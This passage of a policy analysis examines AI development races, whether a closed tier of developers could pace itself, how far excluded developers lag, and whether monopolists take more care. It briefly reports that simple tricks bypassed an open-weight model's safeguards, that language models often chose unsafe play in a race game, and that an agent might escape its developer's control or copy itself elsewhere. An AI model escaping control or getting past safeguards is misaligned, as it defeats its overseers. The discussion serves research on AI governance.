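The term 1 − g is the speed a firm gives up by pacing. When both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than when both pace. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms do better by racing than by pacing, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. The upper cutoff exceeds this amount because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival's progress continues to hurt it. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a firm slightly ahead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

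With α = 2 and β = 1, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in their examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances half as fast as a racing firm. If safety advances nine tenths as fast, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Pacing then becomes possible at a fifth of the danger, because the firms give up much less speed. Pacing is also easier for patient firms, because they give more weight to the higher hazards that come later in a race.

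Between the cutoffs, each firm would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example, a firm with a small lead considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. This small loss is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to. An agreement between members could therefore help even without penalties, by changing what each expects of the other.

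The firms get to pacing by having the leader wait while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. A member determined to stay ahead, as Amodei wants the United States to be, would not accept this. The leader also won't wait if capabilities are already too far above the threshold, because it would lose years of growth and its existing systems would remain dangerous during the pause. The members of a tier set up late might therefore race, even though they would have paced a few years earlier.

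The model also assumes that both firms know how great the hazard is. Real developers disagree widely about this, and a member that thought the hazard was below the lower cutoff would want to race whatever the others believed. On the other hand, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Members that also cared about harm to everyone else would find it easier to pace.

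### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

Firms in the basic model always see each other's capabilities. Real companies use new AI models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a case where rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay, L.

Suppose two members agree to develop at a speed g, below the top speed of 1, and each will go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. A cheat can race for a time L before the other notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g)L. The other member then races too, but it can't close the gap because both are now at top speed. The cheat keeps its extra profits until a disaster occurs. A longer delay in detection allows a bigger lead, and if the delay is long enough, cheating is more profitable than keeping the agreement.

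The members can tolerate longer delays when the danger is greater. This calculation uses the values from the example above and assumes that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold. If the members could tolerate six months of hidden work at a hazard of 0.9, the formula implies that they could tolerate about two months at 0.7 and none at 0.5, the lower cutoff. Below 0.5, openness doesn't help because the members prefer to race anyway. Above the upper cutoff, they can keep pacing however long progress stays hidden.

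Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators such as METR could shorten the delay by revealing what firms have built before they release it. Existing arrangements do this only partly, because OpenAI can ask its evaluators to postpone publication, which leaves rivals as uninformed as if the model were hidden. Members of a tier would need evaluators who reported quickly to the other members.

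An earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that faster news of a rival stopping isn't always better. In the model, two firms advance at full speed until they stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit beyond which neither goes. In one example, competing firms take the technology at most 15% further than one firm would if its rival had never started. The argument for such a limit also works with three or more firms. But if news of a stop arrives very slowly, both firms may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops can't expect its rival to follow in time.

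In another version, each firm thinks its rival might be irrational and never stop, whatever the danger. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which racing carries a 63% risk of disaster per unit of time, which can be read as a year, and each firm sees only an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news that a rival has stopped takes three years on average to arrive, two rational firms can still agree to stop on the same date. If it takes one year, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it had confirmation that the other had stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival would soon follow.

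A partly built inspection system could therefore do harm. In this example, however, the problem arises only when each firm thinks there is roughly a 7% to 12% chance that its rival is rational. If the firms trust each other more than that, faster news only helps. Two governments that had set up a tier together would presumably start with more trust than that.

### When knowing a rival's position adds danger

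Armstrong and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that danger increases as teams know more about each other. In their model, the team with the better combination of capability and risk-taking always wins. A team that knows it is far ahead can take full precautions, but two teams that know they are nearly level will give up almost all safety for a small advantage.

The size and even the direction of this effect depend on how widely capabilities vary. The table gives the probability of disaster that their formulas imply for two teams with an enmity of 0.5, which means that losing to a successful rival is half as bad as a disaster.

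| | Teams know nothing about capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters much more than risk-taking (μ = 5) | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Risk-taking matters more (μ = 1) | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in both rows when teams know nothing about their own or their rival's capability, but members of a tier would know roughly how good their own systems were, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Learning about the rival triples the risk in the upper row but reduces it in the lower row, where a team unsure of its rival takes large risks just in case.

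In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race between two states in which luck matters, so the better-performing side doesn't always win. A parameter m measures how decisive a lead is, and a state that is ahead by k has odds of winning of e^(mk). When capabilities are revealed, states still compete less if they learn they are far apart and more if they learn they are close. When luck matters a lot, even states that are evenly matched have little to gain from cutting corners, so the calming effect of revealing capabilities is stronger.

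In Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's main numerical example, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities until m exceeds about 6, when openness becomes the more dangerous policy. At that value, a state that drops a tenth of all possible precautions raises its chance of beating an equal rival from 50% to about 65%. In a plain-language summary of this work, they conclude that openness seems to help at least in the early, uncertain stages of a technology, but they warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

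It isn't clear whether a small lead in advanced AI would be decisive. Companies have often overtaken each other, which suggests it wouldn't be. But if a slightly better model speeds up research on the next one, a small lead could grow into a large one, and the race would become more decisive just as the systems became more dangerous.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. Instead, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because the United States did most of its building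 after it knew it was ahead, and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

### What members should tell each other

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses of information. In the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu, rivals learn who is ahead and then choose their precautions once, with no agreement that the information could help enforce. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firms keep watching each other, so each knows that if it cheats, the other will stop holding back.

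This suggests that members of a tier should agree on a limit before they reveal how capable their systems are. Otherwise, two members who learned that their systems were equally capable might speed up. Enforcing the limit would require frequent reports on internal models, because with yearly reports a member could cheat undetected for most of a year. The reports would also show who was ahead, but that matters less if the limit stops both members from acting on it.

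Sharing methods is a bigger step than reporting capabilities. In Gan's model, sharing every discovery immediately would end the race. If members shared only some of their methods, they might become more evenly matched but still have secrets worth rushing to exploit. That is the most dangerous position in the models where capabilities are known and small leads are decisive.

### People playing a development race

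There is little laboratory evidence on how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each played a company in a technological race and could see the opponent's previous choice and progress. The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

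In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

The winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The table shows what each player could expect to earn if both always made the same choice, and what participants chose from the second round on.

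| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always chose Safe | Expected earnings if both always chose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 units | 61 units | 64% |
| 60% | 59 units | 27 units | 56% |
| 90% | 59 units | 7 units | 56% |

At the highest risk, two players who raced throughout could expect to earn about an eighth of what two careful players would, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90% risk than at 60%, but found no difference. A separate test of attitudes to gambling didn't predict who would choose Unsafe.

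This is a reason to be cautious about the last row of Fudenberg and Koh's table, where danger alone is enough to make rivals slow down. That result requires developers to respond to danger as if they had calculated carefully, and these participants hardly did. However, they were playing for a few pounds, and a government or company would have far more time and reason to think.

The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing their predictions fail. The clearest is that players copied their opponents. In the simpler analyses, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.3 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time. Copying could help or harm a tier, since people who copy recklessness may also copy restraint. But opponents were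 partly reacting to the player's own earlier choices, so the figure may overstate how much one choice causes the next.

The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind leads to unsafe choices. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe in one of the two fullest analyses and 21% lower odds in the other, though chance could easily explain the second result. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again.

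The experiment also can't show whether two developers would race less than ten would, since every participant had exactly one opponent. A player's recklessness endangered no one else, so the experiment lacked the shared danger that gives the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model a common interest in slowing down.

### Language models in the same game

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five companies. In the first five rounds of two-player races, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33% of the time. Three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%. The human participants averaged 56%, but individuals varied far more than repeated runs of any one model.

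Some models responded to danger much more sharply than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano was cautious most of the time.

Larger groups did not behave in a consistently different way:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% Unsafe | 27% Unsafe | 22% Unsafe |
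| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% Unsafe | 87% Unsafe | 84% Unsafe |

For both models, the rate was highest with four companies and lower with three or five. Pham and colleagues caution that adding a company also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so even a clear trend would not have isolated the effect of group size. The rate varied much more between models than with the number of companies.

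The models may not have understood the game well enough for their choices to count as strategy. When Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. Changing the instructions to describe a company's executive as fond of risk instead of averse to it raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a tier's members would behave, even if AI systems advised them.

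### The arms race inside the nuclear club

The five nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which countries began signing in 1968, are a real example of a small privileged group. Two of them, the United States and the Soviet Union, had far more weapons than the other three. They kept racing each other in the following decades, even though no outsider came close to rivalling them.

In 1968 the United States had nearly 30,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had roughly 9,000. By 1986, around the peak, the American total had fallen to about 23,000 but the Soviet total had risen to roughly 40,000, so the combined stockpile had grown from just under 40,000 to more than 60,000. The American figures are official, but the Soviet ones are outside estimates, and some are as high as 45,000.

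The United States kept competing even as its total fell. It retired many older, shorter-range weapons while more than doubling the number of warheads on missiles and bombers that could reach the Soviet Union. From 1970 it deployed missiles that each carried several warheads aimed at different targets, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years.

In 1972 the two governments agreed to freeze the number of launchers for long-range missiles and to strictly limit defences against those missiles. Satellite images showed how many launchers each side had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement on launchers didn't limit warheads, and both sides put more on each missile. As in the models with hidden progress, restraint was easier to agree on where each side could see what the other was doing. But the two governments had also chosen to leave missiles with multiple warheads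 out of the agreement.

Another treaty, signed in 1979, set lower limits on launchers, but the US Senate never ratified it. In 1987 the two governments agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and to let each other's inspectors visit their sites. The START treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules.

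The number of superpowers can't explain why they began to disarm, because there were also two during the build-up. Relations between them improved greatly in the late 1980s, and the Soviet Union became willing to accept inspections it had long refused. This fits the models in which hostility and hidden progress matter as much as the number of rivals. A defender of a closed tier can still point out that two governments could negotiate the agreements without waiting for dozens of others, and that even China, France and Britain, which had their own nuclear weapons, didn't have to sign.

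Some differences make the comparison too pessimistic for AI. An extra warhead added little danger for the country that built it unless there was a war. An advanced AI agent might escape its developer's control even if no rival attacks, which gives each member a selfish reason to slow down. Stockpile sizes also don't measure how carefully the two sides built their weapons, since a country can add warheads without neglecting safety.

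The nuclear comparison is too hopeful in other ways. Once each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked first, a lead in warheads added little security, and falling somewhat behind was tolerable. A lead in AI might be worth much more if it speeds up further research. Missiles are also easier to count than algorithms. Finally, governments had to pay for their nuclear arsenals, whereas companies that are last to slow down make money from advanced AI.

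The superpowers also had more time. They took four years after 1968 to agree on their first limits and nineteen years to agree to destroy a whole class of missiles. In the AI Futures Project example that Gan uses, three racing developers complete the takeoff in 18 months.

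## How far behind excluded developers could be kept

Even members who trusted each other completely could slow down only as far as they held outsiders back. If they stopped advancing, a secret programme could eventually catch up, and its agents might then be too capable for the members to stop. The members would have to stay ahead of the most capable secret programme, which they may not know exists.

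### The slowest safe pace

Suppose that when a tier begins, the best outsiders can build what its members could build six months earlier. Enforcement then slows the outsiders to 80% of the members' previous speed. If the members pause completely, the outsiders catch up in 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 months. If stricter enforcement slows them to 20%, they catch up in 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months.

Members could also slow down without stopping. If s is their speed and q is the outsiders' speed, both as fractions of the members' former speed, a lag of G months disappears in

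G ÷ (q − s)

months. If s is at least q, the outsiders never catch up, so q is the slowest pace that the members can keep up for good.

| | Outsiders keep 80% of the former speed | Outsiders keep 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Members pause until outsiders draw level | 7.5 months | 30 months |
| Members pause until half the lag is gone | 3.75 months | 15 months |
| Members work at half speed until outsiders draw level | 20 months | Outsiders fall further behind |
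| Slowest pace members can keep up for good | 80% | 20% |

Members would probably have to end a pause well before outsiders caught up, because policing an agent may require better agents, and nobody knows how much better they would need to be.

In Gan's main scenario, a sole developer would stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 69. Outsiders who started six months behind and kept 80% of the racing speed would finish it in (18 + 6) ÷ 0.8 = 30 months, so the sole developer would have less than half the time it wanted. To get all 69 months, it would have to hold outsiders to about 35% of the racing speed.

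Uncertainty about the size of the gap shortens the pause further. If the members know only that the best hidden programme is between two and six months behind, they have to assume two months to be safe. If that programme advances at 80% speed, the members can pause for 2.5 months. Good intelligence could triple the pause, without slowing any outsider down, by showing that the gap is six months.

### How far behind outsiders are now

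Chinese makers of open-weight (downloadable) models are the closest current equivalent to excluded developers, because American export controls already limit the chips they can buy. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, is a running list of results on how far such models lag behind closed ones, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers the lag in hacking ability. Both identify when closed models first performed as well as the best open ones do now.

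| Date of result | Ability tested | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| During 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months | AISI |
| May 2026 | General | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

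A follower whose lag stays constant is moving as fast as the leader. If Epoch AI's two general figures are comparable, the lag grew by one month over seven months, which puts the followers at about 86% of the leaders' speed. AISI's estimates show the lag shrinking, which means the followers are moving faster than the leaders. Export controls may have helped keep the followers a few months behind, but they haven't clearly slowed them since. Holding outsiders to 80% of the leaders' speed might take somewhat stricter enforcement than today's controls, and holding them to 20% would take much stronger measures.

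The true lag could be longer than the table shows. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. Counting the leading companies' unreleased models would probably lengthen it further. But the lag could also be shorter, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and a secret programme would have no reason to publish its strongest work.

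These figures also measure only how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. The length of a pause depends on this catch-up time, which is harder to estimate. Followers learn from leaders, so they would probably slow down as they approached a frontier that had stopped moving.

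A lead of a few months can still be useful. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself, only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had strong abilities of this kind. In their tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI separately found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

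If China were a member of the tier, the strongest outsiders would be in other countries and probably further behind, though they would still have their copies of GLM-5.3.

### Less computing power for the same result

Limiting outsiders' computing power would hold them back, but any fixed limit would weaken over time because better methods and data let developers reach the same capability with less computing each year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computing required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses about 10, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. The top of Barnett's range comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the model that reaches each level of capability with the least computing.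 Its weighted average is 60 but its median is only 16, so the estimate depends a lot on how one combines a few noisy trends.

How long a tier could keep excluded developers behind depends on how fast the computing power needed to train a given model falls. Suppose a hidden programme has 1% of the computing power needed to train today's best model. It could train an equally good one in about four years if the requirement falls threefold a year, in two years if it falls tenfold, and in a little over one year if it falls sixtyfold. To prevent this, the tier's members would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power. Barnett thinks such limits would probably become unworkable at some point, for example if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

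Small programmes might do worse than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement comes from a few methods that save more computing as training runs get larger. In one comparison that Ho describes, replacing an older design with a modern one cut the computing needed by a factor of 6 in a very small run and 26 in a run thirty times larger. But the experiments were tiny, and the paper extrapolates from them by about five orders of magnitude. A programme with 1% of a frontier budget would be far larger than any of these experiments and might get most of the benefit.

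One pair of models in Epoch AI's data suggests that a developer using much less computing power could come close to a leading model within months. In January 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capability index, just below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from the previous August. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much computing power for training, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative.

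Copying may account for some of these gains. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ho gives an early example in which the copy kept 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of its training computation. US lawmakers have accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of extracting capabilities from American models, though the accusation doesn't establish how much of its progress came from copying. A tier would face the same problem if it sold AI services to outsiders, because they could train their own models on the answers. Its members could sell less, but then outsiders would have more reason to build their own systems.

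### Smuggled chips and stolen models

Export controls test whether governments can keep hardware away from a determined buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000. There is also a suspicious gap in trade statistics. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

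Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The total number of smuggled chips is several times that, but they are spread among many buyers, and some may be too old or scattered to use in one large training run.

The controls have still had a large effect on how much AI computing power China gets. About 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chinese factories can't easily fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind through 2030.

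The controls haven't turned a large shortage of chips into a long lag. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as Z.ai and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet Z.ai's models are only months behind the best American ones. This roughly fits Ho's guess. If the computing needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the computing should be about a year behind, and copying could shorten that lag.

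Theft could remove the lag. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the top open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett wants governments to prevent anyone from training catastrophically dangerous models, because nobody could verify afterwards that every copy was gone. The members of a tier would instead go on building the most dangerous models, and one successful theft would give an outsider a model that years of chip limits had kept it from training.

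### What exclusion does to outsiders' motives

The lag also depends on how hard outsiders try to catch up. Barnett points out that states expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect, and that they may not want to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. Without those inspections, even a state with no secret programme would have trouble proving that it had none. These problems would also arise under a ban that binds every country, but a tiered system gives outsiders an extra reason to cheat because the enforcing countries are exempt.

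A secret programme would need people as well as chips. Relatively few researchers can advance frontier AI, so Barnett thinks rivals might notice if a government recruited them. That safeguard would weaken once AI systems could do the research themselves.

Members could try to make outsiders want to stay out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses a formal model to examine when a leader can do this by sharing technology. Two states, one ahead of the other, decide in each period whether to pay for research. Research may produce useful everyday advances, and it may cause accidents that hurt both states. At some unknown point, one more advance produces transformative AI. The state that gets there first gains a great deal, and the other loses.

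Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The laggard gets useful technology without having to develop it, the leader is sure of reaching transformative AI first, and both suffer fewer accidents. If either side breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

A laggard that is very close behind won't accept the deal, because it has a good chance of winning the race. If the laggard is very far behind, the leader won't offer the deal, because it expects to win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries. In one numerical example, the laggard prefers to race when it is one discovery behind, both sides accept the deal when it is two behind, and the leader refuses when it is three or more behind. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

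A large gap doesn't always prevent a race. If everyday advances are worth little, a developer that is far enough behind will stop racing, sometimes without being offered anything in return. If they are worth a great deal compared with the harm from accidents, no gap prevents a race, because both sides always want to do their own research. Companies now earn large sums from AI, so this second case seems worth taking seriously.

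Lowering the stakes can also prevent a deal. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing from 4 units to 1, the laggard would accept the deal however far behind it was, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to offer it.

Stricter enforcement can therefore undermine a bargain between the tier's members and outsiders. Members want a long lead so that they can slow down, but outsiders who are too far behind to threaten them cannot make them keep their promises. Cash payments have this weakness in the model. The gap widens while the leader pays, until the leader can safely stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again. Selling access to AI services without revealing how they work would probably have the same weakness as cash, because members could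 cut off outsiders who had fallen too far behind to respond.

A pause also leaves members with nothing new to share. They could hand over older technology, but that would shorten the lag just as the outsiders' own research would. In the earlier example, giving outsiders a fifth of a month's progress every month would close the six-month lag in 30 months. That is still four times as long as the pause could last with outsiders working at 80%.

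In a version of the model where the leader can't see whether the laggard is cheating, the laggard may still keep to the deal if transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely and harmful, since an accident would reveal the cheating. But the model has only one laggard. A real tier of trusted enforcers would face many, and some might be too close to the leaders to accept an offer while others were too far behind to receive one.

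Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that it should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries, including several that could have built a bomb fairly soon, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them. The superpowers then added promises to share civilian nuclear technology. Around 40 countries can now build nuclear weapons and nine have them, though alliances with nuclear powers also help explain why so few do.

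Historians and political scientists disagree about how much sharing civilian nuclear technology helped to limit the spread of weapons. One historian denies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain in which countries gave up weapons in return for this technology, and some studies find that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. A similar trade would be harder to manage with AI, because an excluded developer can connect the AI services it receives into an agent much more easily than a country can turn a power station into a bomb.

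## Whether a developer without rivals takes more care

If enforcement works and a sole developer has several years before any outsider could catch up, it would have time to test its systems thoroughly but might have little reason to. In Gan's model, a sole developer nearly stops its research, but real monopolists may behave differently. The evidence about them comes from banks, vehicle inspection stations, nuclear power plants and the wartime atomic bomb programme, and none of it involves AI.

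### What a sole developer stands to lose

A sole developer bears all of the AI industry's losses from a disaster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a disaster would cost AI companies $1 trillion and everyone else $99 trillion. If ten equal companies share the industry, each loses $100 billion, or 0.1% of the total. A sole developer loses $1 trillion, or 1%. Its stake is ten times as large, but it still has no financial reason to care about the $99 trillion that others would lose.

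A monopolist may be slow to develop a new product because it replaces one the monopolist already sells, as the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in a 1962 essay on invention. If a company earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $15 billion from a better one, the better model adds $5 billion a year. A newcomer that took over the market with the better model would gain the full $15 billion, so it has more reason to pay for the research.

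This effect may be weak for advanced AI. If the next system would earn $200 billion a year, a monopolist already earning $10 billion would gain $190 billion by building it, nearly as much as the $200 billion a newcomer would gain. Arrow also assumed that nobody could enter the monopolist's market. If a sole developer expects an outsider to build the better system anyway, it expects to lose its old profits whatever it does, so it has no reason to protect them by waiting.

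Arrow's argument applies to safety research too. A company with rivals might win many new customers by making its model more reliable, but a sole developer already has those customers, so it has less to gain.

John Hicks, another economist, wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Managers who don't have to compete for customers can take some of the benefit as comfort instead of money. For an AI developer, a quiet life might mean unhurried testing, but it might also mean skipping tedious safety work, since no rival would expose the developer's faults and its customers couldn't leave. Arrow and Hicks therefore give better reasons to expect a sole developer to be slow than to expect it to be careful.

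### When to release a system that might be unsafe

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models the decision to release an AI system that may be dangerous. A developer can release the system in the first of two periods and find out what happens, or test it in the first period and release it in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. The test detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one.

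A safe system earns the developer 1 unit of profit per period and gives its users a benefit of C. An unsafe system causes harm of D, of which the developer pays L. After a harmful release, the developer can stop the harm by withdrawing the system.

Let λ be the probability that the system is unsafe. If both periods count equally and the test catches more than half of unsafe systems, a sole developer releases immediately when λ is below

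1/(1 + βL),

never releases when λ is above

1/(1 + (1 − β)L),

and tests first in between. The best policy for society has the same form, with D/(1 + C) in place of L. A sole developer therefore makes the right choice if its liability equals D/(1 + C), and is too hasty if its liability is lower.

The next table illustrates what this implies if the test catches 80% of unsafe systems, users gain as much as the developer earns (C = 1), and an unsafe system does 20 units of harm.

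| | Releases immediately | Tests first | Never releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole developer that would pay 1 unit | Risk below 56% | 56–83% | Above 83% |
| Sole developer that would pay 10 units (also the best policy for society) | Risk below 11% | 11–33% | Above 33% |

The developer in the upper row has no rival, but it would still release an untested system that has a 50% chance of being unsafe.

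A rival can lead a developer to skip testing. Suppose the test is perfect, the developer would pay 1 unit, and the risk is 55%. A sole developer would test first, because releasing immediately loses 0.1 units on average and reveals nothing the test wouldn't. With two developers, whichever releases first keeps more of the market if the other joins later. Suppose also that their technologies are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. If the first to release would keep 80% of the market, both release immediately, whatever each expects the other to do. At 70%, each releases immediately if it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. At 60%, both test first.

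Having a rival can also lead a developer to delay release. When tests are poor and the two technologies are similar, each developer may prefer to let the other go first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues call the result insufficient entry, because the two would have earned more by agreeing to release. But if the possible harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither developer releases early. A sole developer has no rival's release to learn from, so if its tests are poor, it can learn more only by trying the system on the public.

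The model leaves out spending on safety, so it can't show whether a monopolist would build better systems or only release them later. It also assumes that a developer can withdraw an unsafe system, which would be impossible if an agent had already copied itself to other people's computers. Releasing early would then have no value as an experiment, and a developer that understood this would have more reason to test before release.

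### Banks with profits to protect

The longest-running argument about whether competition makes companies reckless concerns banking. For decades American regulators limited the interest banks could pay on deposits and made it hard for new banks to open. A bank's charter (its licence to operate) was therefore valuable, and a bank that failed would lose it. The government also insured deposits, so depositors had little reason to avoid risky banks, and the insurance fee did not rise with a bank's risk.

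Suppose a bank with insured deposits can make a bet that is equally likely to earn $30 million or ruin the bank. If the bank's future profits are worth $50 million, the bet is bad for its owners. If new competitors reduce that value to $20 million, the bet becomes attractive, because the owners would lose only the $20 million if the bank failed, and the insurer would repay the depositors.

*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether this explains why American banks had so much trouble in the 1980s. Keeley's 1988 working paper describes a sample of 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Banks with more market power, which Keeley inferred from a high market value relative to the book value of their assets, held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that the depositors with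 the most to lose thought these banks were safer. Good management could explain part of this, since a well-run bank would be both valuable and safe even in a competitive market.

Later work supports Keeley with qualifications. Jokipii (2009) finds a concave relationship between charter value and capital from 1986 to 2008, in which each extra dollar of charter value went with less extra capital than the one before. Very large monopoly profits might therefore lead to little more caution than fairly large ones. Meyer and Fuchs (2015), in *The effects of market power on bank performance*, study small American banks during the financial crisis. About 13% of them kept the highest supervisory rating throughout 2006–2011, and market power was one of the factors correlated with doing so.

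*The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005) calls the earlier evidence "mixed" and argues that concentration can also make banks riskier. A bank with little competition can charge borrowers more interest. Borrowers who owe more have to take bigger risks to repay their loans, and more of them default, so the bank's loans become riskier even if its managers are cautious.

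*Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* compares this theory with Keeley's charter-value theory, using data on about 2,500 American banks in 2003 and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. Banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail, which contradicts Keeley's theory. Boyd, Jalal and De Nicolò (2007) also found no trade-off between competition and stability.

Keeley's mechanism is easier to apply to AI than Boyd and de Nicoló's, because it requires only a company with valuable future profits that a disaster would destroy. Theirs depends on how borrowers react to interest rates, and AI developers don't lend money. But the banking results are too mixed to support a confident prediction about an industry with one company.

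### Inspectors who please their customers

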